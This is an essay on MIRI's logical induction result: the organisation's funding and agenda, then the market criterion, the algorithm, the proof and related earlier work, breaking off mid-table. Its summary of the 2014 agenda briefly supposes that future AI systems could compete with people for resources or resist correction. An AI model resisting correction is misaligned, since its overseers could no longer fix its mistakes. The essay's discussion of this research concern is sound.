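# Logical induction as evidence for funding agent foundations research

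## What was MIRI asking donors to pay for?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in September 2016. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research in mathematics and computer science aimed at making future AI systems safe. It depends on donations, and MIRI and its supporters soon offered the paper to donors as a sign that an unusual kind of research could produce real results. A donor in 2016 had reason to care both whether the paper contained good mathematics and whether it helped to make AI safe.

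MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Much of what outsiders know about its finances and early history comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and became one of its largest funders. According to the foundation, the institute spent several years mainly explaining the dangers of advanced AI through public writing, conversations with intellectuals and a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and turned to technical research.

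By the autumn of 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $1.75 million a year and seven technical research staff, plus a few contractors. In 2015 it had received roughly $1.6 million, of which $167,000 came from grants and the rest from donations. It spent most of its money on people. Nate Soares, the executive director, told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year he would pay nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. A donation to MIRI helped pay a small group of mathematicians to work on the research agenda they had published in 2014.

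### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014 under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". It retitled the agenda in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second programme, on machine learning, that it was about to pursue in parallel, according to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The new title gave the older programme its current name, agent foundations, which refers to research on the basic theory of how an AI system should reason and decide.

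In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected that AI systems would eventually exceed people in general reasoning. They argued that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with a carelessly chosen goal would tend to compete with people for those resources. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they saw three difficulties in building one. Its makers must get it to pursue the goals they give it, and they must state beneficial goals precisely. Since the early versions will contain mistakes, they must also ensure that the system helps them correct it and does not resist.

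Four of the agenda's six topics belong to highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of agent foundations that seeks complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. One of the four is logical uncertainty, which led to logical induction. The other three are about how a system can learn about a world that contains it, what it means for a program to have had other options when its code fixes what it will do, and how a system can trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict. The two topics outside HRAD are systems that accept correction and systems that learn human values.

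Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few other people were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI. They thought program verification, the mathematical checking of software, was absolutely crucial for reliable programs, but left it out because an active research community already worked on it. They acknowledged the obvious complaint that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound more like general AI research than safety research, but argued that progress on these topics, while it might well help people design intelligent systems of any kind, would help markedly more with designing aligned ones.

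### Why theory before the machines exist

Most engineering does not wait for a finished theory, so Soares and Fallenstein had to argue that this case was different. Part of their argument was that testing has limits. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that gives out a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell would never have seen this solution if they had run the search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that tests cannot by themselves justify confidence in a system that may find plans its programmers never imagined. The programmers also need to know exactly what problem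 the system is supposed to solve, and why they should expect this particular system to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that work on stating the problem could begin straight away, although understanding the particular system would have to wait until it existed.

Their model for this was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves do not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by tracing every possible sequence of moves and working backwards from the ends. No computer can trace them all, so the method was unusable as it stood, but it gave practical chess programmers the concepts they needed. Soares told the same story at greater length in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay for the organisation's summer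 2015 fundraiser, and noted that forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion.

The essay also explains how MIRI looked for problems, which was to ask what we would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. For example, nobody knows how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. The known brute-force methods treat each hypothesis about the world as a black box that predicts what the machine will observe, so a program using them cannot count the carbon atoms in the world a hypothesis describes. Soares thought that if a problem remains unsolved even with unlimited computing power, some basic concept is probably missing, and that MIRI's job was to supply such concepts. He cited probability theory as a precedent. For centuries, people who tried to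 reason carefully about chance ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject proper foundations. Engineers now use the theory constantly, although they do not build perfect probabilistic reasoners.

Soares chose these examples because the theory in them proved useful. They leave open whether the builders of advanced AI will need MIRI's theory. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application has often come before theory, and that people might reach superintelligence with heuristics they poorly understood. But they denied that anyone could then align the result. A donor who doubted this claim had much less reason to give, and the agenda supports it mostly by analogy. Soares and Fallenstein also acknowledged that work begun this early might turn out to be irrelevant, but they judged that making no preparations carried substantially larger risks.

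### Betting on a digit of pi

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic already settles but that a reasoner has not had time to work out. Suppose someone offers to sell you a ticket that pays one dollar if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi determines the digit, and a laptop could compute it in moments, but you have no laptop and must decide soon. There are ten possible digits and you have no reason to favour any of them, so about ten cents seems a fair price.

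A ticket on a coin toss would be different, because you can only find out how the coin landed by looking. Bayes' theorem gives a good account of how to change your mind after you look. With the digit of pi there is nothing to look at, and thinking alone can and should change your price for the ticket.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory rules out the ten-cent price. If A implies B, the theory requires that P(A) ≤ P(B), so you cannot be more confident of A than of something that follows from it. Suppose the digit is a 7. That is then a fact of arithmetic, and in logic a fact of arithmetic follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives probability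 1 to "it is not a 7" and leaves 0 for the 7. The price must be either one dollar or nothing, depending on a digit that you have not computed.

This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to it in the 1960s, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking took up. Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without falling into paradox.

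Soares and Fallenstein thought the gap mattered for AI because almost all practical reasoning involves it. A system predicting what a plan will lead to, or what a piece of software will do when it runs, may have all the relevant facts but lack the time to work out their consequences. Game theory and the standard tools of probability assume that it has already worked them out. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein could not say exactly what a solution would look like. They wrote that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable, or even possible, in a system of probabilities for logical sentences. Donors to this line of work were therefore paying partly for a precise statement of the problem.

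The 2016 paper supplied a criterion and an algorithm that meets it. Roughly, the criterion requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profit from the algorithm's stated probabilities while risking only a limited loss. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the blog post announcing the result, described the algorithm as "theoretical rather than practical", and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

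### Deconfusion

MIRI later popularised the word "deconfusion" for what such a result is good for. In a November 2018 research update for MIRI, Soares defined it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700, he wrote, were no less confused. By the age of twenty he could think about infinity without trouble because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians had produced. He was not as good a mathematician as those of 1700, or as Georg Cantor, who in the nineteenth century worked out what it means for one infinite collection to be larger than another. Once somebody has resolved a confusion, other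 people can benefit with fairly little effort.

On this view, the fact that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction is not an objection to it. Soares made this point in the same update for MIRI, writing that "the point of these theories is just deconfusion". A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. Now they could, and he was excited about that rather than any particular theorem in the paper. He added that they were still partly confused.

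In 2018, two years after the result, Soares listed logical induction among MIRI's successes at "deconfusion". The label was new, although MIRI had spoken of conceptual tools and theoretical foundations in 2014 and 2015, and the argument from chess makes much the same case. Nobody had set a standard for deconfusion in advance that the paper then met. The 2018 update also quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without the concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". She observed that the organisation "got all excited about Logical Induction" although the work had only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

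### The donor's difficulty

Donors to a charity that hands out mosquito nets can ask how many it handed out, but MIRI had nothing comparable to count. Robert Wiblin, a supporter of the cause, described the problem in *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation* in February 2016, seven months before the logical induction paper appeared. Wiblin (2016) wrote that he could judge the arguments for worrying about AI and form a view of whether the people at MIRI were competent and trustworthy, but he could not judge the quality of their past research or tell whether some other set of priorities would clearly be better. For people without the technical background, he said, giving to MIRI was "partly an act of faith".

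Referees and hiring committees normally do some of this judging for donors, but MIRI was outside the universities and published little in academic journals and conferences. Its work often fell between academic subfields, and Open Philanthropy thought that relatively few people clearly had the right background to evaluate it. The foundation itself found the work especially difficult to assess, even though it had far more time and expertise than any individual donor. Soares gave another reason in his 2018 update for MIRI. He knew of no AI venue that would accept a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now less so, and he thought such results tend to sound obvious once stated.

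A theorem partly solves this problem. A mathematician can judge whether a proof is correct and whether it was hard to find, even if they have no opinion about AI risk or think the worry is silly. That gives a donor in Wiblin's position outside evidence about the quality of the research, one of the things he could not judge himself. It does much less to resolve his doubt about priorities, since a group can prove a fine theorem about the wrong problem. But there was so little other evidence that one clear result could change opinions a lot.

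### Main events, 2014 to 2018

- **23 December 2014:** MIRI released its technical research agenda.
- **June 2015:** Soares took over as MIRI's executive director.
- **About March 2016:** MIRI described the open problem in logical uncertainty that Garrabrant then set out to solve.
- **May 2016:** MIRI announced a second research programme, on machine learning.
- **August 2016:** Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research; the date is from the grant record of Good Ventures.
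- **12 September 2016:** MIRI announced "Logical Induction".
- **16 September 2016:** MIRI opened its annual fundraiser, with a basic target of $750,000.
- **October 2017:** Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years.
- **8 November 2017:** MIRI told its supporters about the new award in MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).
- **November 2018:** MIRI published Soares's account of deconfusion and said that it would keep most new results private by default.

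## What does the logical induction theorem say, and how is it proved?

A deductive process publishes more and more proved sentences, day by day. The theorem states that for every such process there is a computer program that assigns sentences probabilities that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. The definitions treat a probability as the price of a share in a sentence, which is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) a probability of 0.75 must be willing to buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents.

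A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in work published in the 1930s, used Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Avoiding Dutch books is too strict a test for mathematical beliefs. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that you don't to make a Dutch book against you, so nobody passes without logical omniscience. Logical induction keeps the test but weakens the bookmaker, who has limited computing time and whose winnings must grow without limit. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on a mathematics blog, describes the logical induction criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition.

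### The market

Time is divided into days, and by day n the deductive process has published a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, none of which it ever withdraws. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. You can picture the process as a community of mathematicians who submit checked proofs to a public database. It may be very slow, and a good reasoner should be able to predict what it will publish.

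A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each list gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. The definition doesn't require the prices to be consistent with one another. A market may charge 0.60 for φ and 0.50 for "not φ", and traders can then profit from the inconsistency.

A trader is a program that produces one trading strategy a day. Its running time on day n must be polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Each strategy is a formula for how many shares to buy, with the prices as variables. For example, a trader might buy 10 × (0.6 − price of φ) shares of φ, where a negative number means a sale. Traders may sell shares they don't own, in which case they owe a dollar per share if the sentence is true. A formula can use the price of any sentence on any day up to day n. It can combine prices and constants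 by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero. All these operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

The proof would fail if traders' formulas were not required to be continuous in the prices. The algorithm has to set today's prices based on how traders will respond to them, so prices and trades depend on each other. Using a standard technique of Gödel's, logicians can build a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could buy a share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would make money at every price, because χ is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells. But a continuous formula cannot jump from buying to selling. If it buys at one price and sells at another, it does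 neither at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price.

On any given day most shares have not paid out, and some never will, so the definition uses worlds to value what a trader holds. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". A statement that begins "for every x" counts as a single unit, regardless of what follows those words. A world consistent with Dₙ can therefore contain a mathematical contradiction that the deductive process has not yet exposed, and it is ruled out once the process exposes it. This notion of consistency is very weak, but a program can check it with a truth table, whereas no program can decide in general whether a set of statements is consistent with arithmetic.

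Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in Dₙ, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though the process will never publish either φ or ψ on its own. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) explain in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, a market that paid out only on proof would estimate the chance that somebody proves a sentence. Valuing shares by what they are worth in each remaining world lets an unprovable sentence keep a sensible price, and it makes the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to one dollar.

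A trader exploits the market if its net worth, counting both cash and shares, has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days n and all worlds consistent with that day's Dₙ. A market meets the logical induction criterion relative to the deductive process, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

When the market charges $0.60 for φ and $0.50 for "not φ", a trader can sell one share of each and collect $1.10. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.10, without needing to know what φ means. If the market repeats the mistake every day, the trader is $0.10 × n ahead after n days in every world. Its net worth never falls below zero and has no upper bound, so the market fails the criterion. A trader that sells a whole share of each whenever the two prices add up to more than $1 breaks the continuity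 rule, but one that sells a number of shares equal to the excess is allowed. It sells 0.10 shares of each and earns $0.01 a day, so its profit is still unbounded. If the prices were $0.40 and $0.50, buying one share of each would earn $0.10.

If the market makes this mistake on only a thousand days, the trader who sells whole shares earns $100 and then stops, and the market can still meet the criterion. If you take any logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day.

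The limit on traders' computing time is adjustable. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and states that the definition already covers stronger traders in a sense. On a suitably sparse sequence of days, a logical inductor's prices resist traders that run in exponential time. Requiring resistance only to faster, simpler traders would make the reasoner need less computation but also make it less capable.

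### The algorithm

According to the theorem, a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof constructs one from three parts, called the budgeter, the trading firm and the market maker.

The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and returns a modified trader that can never lose more than b. Suppose the budget is $5 and there is a remaining world in which the trader's past trades have lost $3. In that world it has $2 left. If today's trade could lose $4 there, the budgeter halves the whole trade. In general it computes, for each remaining world W,

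1 / max(1, loss from today's trade in W ÷ money left in W),

and multiplies the trade by the smallest of these numbers. If the trader's losses have already reached b in some world that was consistent at the time, the budgeter cancels all its later trades. A trader whose losses never come near b trades exactly as before.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm with a simpler rule, which rejects any order that the trader can't afford. Contrary to what they write, this can make a difference, because rejection is not continuous.

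For example, a buyer with one dollar might want two shares at any price, while a seller offers one share at any price. At prices up to 50 cents, the buyer can afford both shares, so demand exceeds supply by one share. Above 50 cents, the rule rejects the buyer's order, so supply exceeds demand by one share, and no price balances the market. The budgeter instead shrinks the buyer's order continuously to 1/price shares above 50 cents, so the two orders balance at a price of one dollar.

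The trading firm combines all the efficient traders into one. To list them, it lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. Each day it runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the firm uses it, and otherwise that trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n the firm uses only the first n traders, so its work each day is finite.

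Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a given trader needs, so the firm runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget at once ($1, $2, $3 and so on). It multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so that copy can lose at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. These maximum losses add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. Although there are infinitely many budgets, the firm can add up the day's trades in finite time, because beyond a certain size the budget doesn't affect that day's trade. The firm outputs one formula for the day's combined order, with the day's prices as unknowns.

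The market maker takes this formula and looks for prices at which the order cannot make money. One rule for adjusting prices adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous and turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list, so it must leave at least one list unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

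At such a list of prices, the firm can buy shares in a sentence only if the price is already 1, since otherwise the rule would push the price up. Likewise, it can sell only at a price of 0. A share is always worth between 0 and 1 dollar, so the firm's order makes no money in any world.

Suppose the firm's only order is for 10 × (0.6 − price) shares of a single sentence. At a price of 0.5 it buys one share, at 0.7 it sells one, and at 0.6 it does nothing. The adjustment rule changes a price p to p + 10 × (0.6 − p), or 6 − 9p, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The rule leaves only 0.6 unchanged, so the market sets the price there.

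Applying the rule repeatedly would not find this price, because starting from 0.5 it gives 1, then 0, then 1, and so on forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable price exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and the exact prices may not be fractions. The market maker therefore goes through every finite list of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world on day n. On day 1 the limit is 50 cents, so a price of 0.5 would pass, because the firm buys one share and gains exactly 50 cents if the sentence is true. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so the price has to be within 0.0003 of 0.6.

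With several traders, the price is a compromise. For example, the first trader on the list might demand 10 × (0.6 − price) shares and the second 10 × (0.8 − price), with budgets too large to limit either order. The firm gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so their weighted orders cancel at a price of about 0.67, where the first trader sells to the second. If the deductive process later publishes the sentence, the second trader gains and the first loses. A trader that keeps losing runs out of money to bet with, so the prices come to reflect the strategies that work.

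### The proof

Suppose, for contradiction, that some efficient trader exploits the prices that this algorithm produces. This trader is in some place k on the firm's list. The firm leaves out its trades for the first k − 1 days, but this changes the trader's net worth by only a bounded amount. An exploiting trader's losses are also bounded, so some budget b is large enough never to restrict its trades. The copy of the trader with that budget therefore also exploits the market.

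The firm holds a fixed fraction, 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, of that copy's position, and the rest of its holdings can lose at most $2. As the copy's net worth grows without limit, so does the firm's. But the market maker limits the firm's gain to $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on, a total of no more than $1. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The argument does not depend on what the sentences are about. The algorithm receives only a stream of statements from the deductive process, such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", so it works equally well for arithmetic and for set theory.

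### What every logical inductor does

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that a good method should have, many taken from earlier writers. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to secure only two of them: that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten followed, each proved by showing that some efficient trader could exploit a market that lacked the property. In what follows, the deductive process eventually settles everything that some consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove.

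**Convergence.** For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit, P∞(φ), as n grows. If a price kept swinging between below 0.4 and above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents each time. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, it would profit every time, but its possible losses along the way would be unbounded, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

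**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability. Every theorem has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). So if φ implies ψ, then P∞(φ) ≤ P∞(ψ). Under ordinary probability theory, this rule meant that the claim about the digit of pi had to be priced at one dollar or nothing, but a logical inductor has to satisfy the rule exactly only in the limit.

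A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for under 50 cents, another for under 25, another for under 12.5, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for less than a dollar in total. The sentence is always true in some world consistent with what has been proved so far, and the trader's wealth in such worlds would grow without limit. This counts as exploiting the market even though the shares never pay out.

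Because of this caution, logical inductors fail a condition that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, which is that confidence in "every number has property F" should approach certainty as a reasoner checks all the cases. If F holds for every number but the theory cannot prove the general statement, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the method gives no information on how a statement about a particular number relates to "there is a number such that...". This slightly overstates the problem, because a particular case implies the existence claim and so cannot have a higher limiting price. But the price of the existence claim may stay above anything that the particular cases justify.

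A logical inductor learns provable sentences early. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even if proving them takes vastly longer than writing them down. If the sentences are all refutable instead, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given the input n. The deductive process can prove each φₙ only by running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ or far longer. A logical inductor nevertheless gives φₙ a price close to 1 by day n, for all large enough n. If it kept underpricing these statements, a trader could repeatedly buy shares and profit once the proofs arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved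 formulas after checking enough of them.

This property separates logical induction from a trivial method, also right about everything in the limit, that prices every sentence at 0 until its proof appears and at 1 afterwards. The property extends to relations between sentences. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and a program can efficiently list the groups, the seven prices come to total about 3 long before anybody knows which three are true.

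**Pseudorandom sequences.** Suppose that the theory can prove or disprove each of the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, that a fraction p of them is true, and that no efficient rule can pick out an infinite selection with a different fraction of truths, even by using the market's prices. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If the prices kept falling below p, a trader could buy at those moments and profit on average. To preserve continuity, the exact definition lets a rule select sentences partially, with weights between 0 and 1.

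This result applies to the ten-cent ticket on a digit of pi, with two qualifications. First, the paper uses digits whose positions grow extremely fast, because a program can calculate the nth digit in polynomial time, and traders who did so would drive its price to nearly 0 or 1 by day n. Second, the theorem assumes that no efficient method predicts those digits, which nobody has proved. Under that assumption, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents along the sequence, but the theorem does not guarantee that price for any single digit, such as the 87,653rd.

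A related result concerns calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Suppose a logical inductor prices infinitely many sentences in such a sequence at about 80 cents. If the fraction of those sentences that are true settles, it settles at about 80%. The fraction may never settle, for instance when the sentences come in ever larger blocks, each entirely true or entirely false. Then the prices can look badly wrong for long stretches, even if nobody could have done better.

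**Knowledge of its own current probabilities.** A theory that can describe computer programs can also describe the program that sets the prices, so a logical inductor puts prices on statements about its own prices. Suppose φₙ is an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, with bounds aₙ and bₙ. The price on day n of the statement "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" approaches 1 if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between the bounds, and 0 if it lies outside them. The result gives no guarantee when Pₙ(φₙ) is within a margin δₙ of a bound, but one can choose margins that shrink to zero.

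That exception allows for the sentence χₙ from the continuity argument, which is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5. The theorem states that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.5. If the price were clearly lower, χₙ would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, χₙ would be false and they would sell. The price ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. For any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price likewise approaches p.

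In a comparison from Garrabrant and colleagues, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident in the claim gives you reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you reason to believe it. Your probability therefore ends up extremely close to 80%, and you are unsure whether the scanner will read it as below 80%.

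**Self-trust.** Let m be a day later than n, chosen by a rule that is not too hard to compute. A logical inductor's price for φₙ today comes to equal the average price that it expects on day m:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)] → 0,

where Eₙ is an expected value calculated from today's prices. It never settles into pricing a kind of sentence at 30 cents while expecting, on average, to raise the price to 60.

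A reasoner can satisfy this equation without trusting its future self. Suppose it gives φ a probability of one half and is certain that its future self will give φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected future probability is one half, as the equation requires, but it does not trust its future self. Trust would mean, roughly, that if the reasoner learns it will later give φ a probability above p, it gives φ a probability of at least p now.

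Stated so simply, the condition is wrong. Let φ be true exactly when your later probability for φ is below p. On learning that the later probability will be above p, you should conclude that φ is false. The actual theorem therefore blurs the threshold. Let I be 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p and 1 if it is at least p + δ, rising in a straight line between the two. Then

Eₙ[I × (1 if φₙ is true, 0 if not)] ≥ p × Eₙ[I],

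with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, the reasoner expects that sentences which it will later rate above p are true at least a fraction p of the time. Ordinary logic cannot provide the corresponding guarantee. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong theory that proves "if I can prove a contradiction, then it is true" is inconsistent.

### Speed, bounds and decisions

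The 2016 paper describes the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" but gives no formula for it. The time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which the definition leaves open. The criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the reasoner's. With only 50 independent sentences, the budgeter's truth table can have about 10¹⁵ rows. If the market maker tried only prices in whole cents, it would still face about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the actual search covers all fractions.

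Every property above holds in the limit, or for all n beyond some unknown day, and a faster algorithm would not fix this lack of bounds. No logical inductor for a theory that can describe computer programs has a computable rule that takes a sentence and a margin of error and returns a day after which the price is within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies is impossible. The program would search for a proof of φ while checking its price after the days the rule returns for smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the program finds a proof. If it isn't, the limiting price is below 1, so the program eventually finds a price outside the margin after the day the rule returned, which shows that φ is not a theorem. Someone who looks up a price on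 a particular day therefore has no general way to know how far to rely on it.

The algorithm also does not choose what to think about. If you want to know about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, it has no way to concentrate its effort on related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is not a decision-making algorithm. A program that chooses among three actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, even though its code already determines which it will take. The suppositions that it takes the other two actions are therefore logically false, and a logical inductor's prices for them go to zero. Before then, the inductor may well give reasonable answers to "what if" questions about those actions, but the paper does not prove that it does.

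## What had been tried before, and what did the result add?

Most of the ideas behind logical induction had been published by 2016. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that nobody can obey the laws of probability without logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker form of consistency for reasoners who lack it. Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967, using a version of the Dutch book argument in which a set of bets counts against you only if it loses money in every situation you cannot yet rule out. So even if A implies B, you may be more confident of A than of B until you learn of the implication. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the same change in 2014.

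Garrabrant and colleagues call their approach similar in spirit to Hacking's, and their definition of exploitation likewise considers every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. But Hacking's rule gives no guidance about relationships you suspect but cannot prove. Suppose you have run a slow program on a thousand inputs and it printed 0, 1 or 2 each time. You would expect one of those numbers for the next input, but the rule doesn't require you to, because you have proved nothing about that input.

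### Probabilities over whole theories

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that an assignment of probabilities to sentences obeys the laws of probability if and only if it is a weighted mixture of complete theories. A complete theory settles every sentence one way or the other without contradiction. Each theory in the mixture contains every theorem, so the mixture gives every theorem probability 1, and no program can compute it. A program can at best approach such a mixture over time.

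Abram Demski, who later worked with MIRI, published a method that does this in 2012. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant. You choose a computer program by tossing coins, so that short programs are likelier than long ones, and read its output as a list of mathematical claims. If the claims are consistent with the axioms and with everything accepted so far, you accept them all. Otherwise you discard the program. You repeat this forever. The accepted claims end up settling every sentence, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is among them. If a 20-bit program prints a single sentence that the axioms don't refute, that sentence gets a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, because the program has that chance of coming up on the first draw. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, but one can approximate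 it increasingly well by searching for longer proofs of contradiction.

Marcus Hutter and three co-authors proposed a different set of probabilities in 2013. Theirs satisfies Gaifman's condition that a reasoner who checks every case of a general claim should approach certainty about it. But Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can even approach these probabilities. They also showed, more generally, that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's condition if it also avoids extreme probabilities for unproved sentences and becomes even weakly consistent in the limit. Logical inductors fail the condition, as must any computable method with their other properties.

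A computable method with consistent limiting probabilities had existed for four years when *Logical Induction* appeared, and the paper credits Demski with it. But consistency in the limit is a weak requirement, because a method can meet it even if it corrects its probabilities only after proofs are found.

### Two partial solutions in April 2016

On 21 April 2016, less than five months before announcing logical induction, MIRI released two papers on how to make good predictions about logical claims before they are proved. In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), MIRI described them as perhaps its most significant results of the past year.

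The slow program illustrates what each paper achieved. Suppose it prints 2 on a tenth of its inputs, in no pattern that anyone can quickly detect, and prints 0 or 1 on the rest according to a complicated rule. A good reasoner who cannot yet run the program on input n should give 2 a probability of 10% and divide the remaining 90% between 0 and 1. The table gives invented probabilities that each method could produce without breaking its guarantees.

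| Method | Prints 0 | Prints 1 | Prints 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 80% | 80% | 10% | 170% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 35% | 135% |
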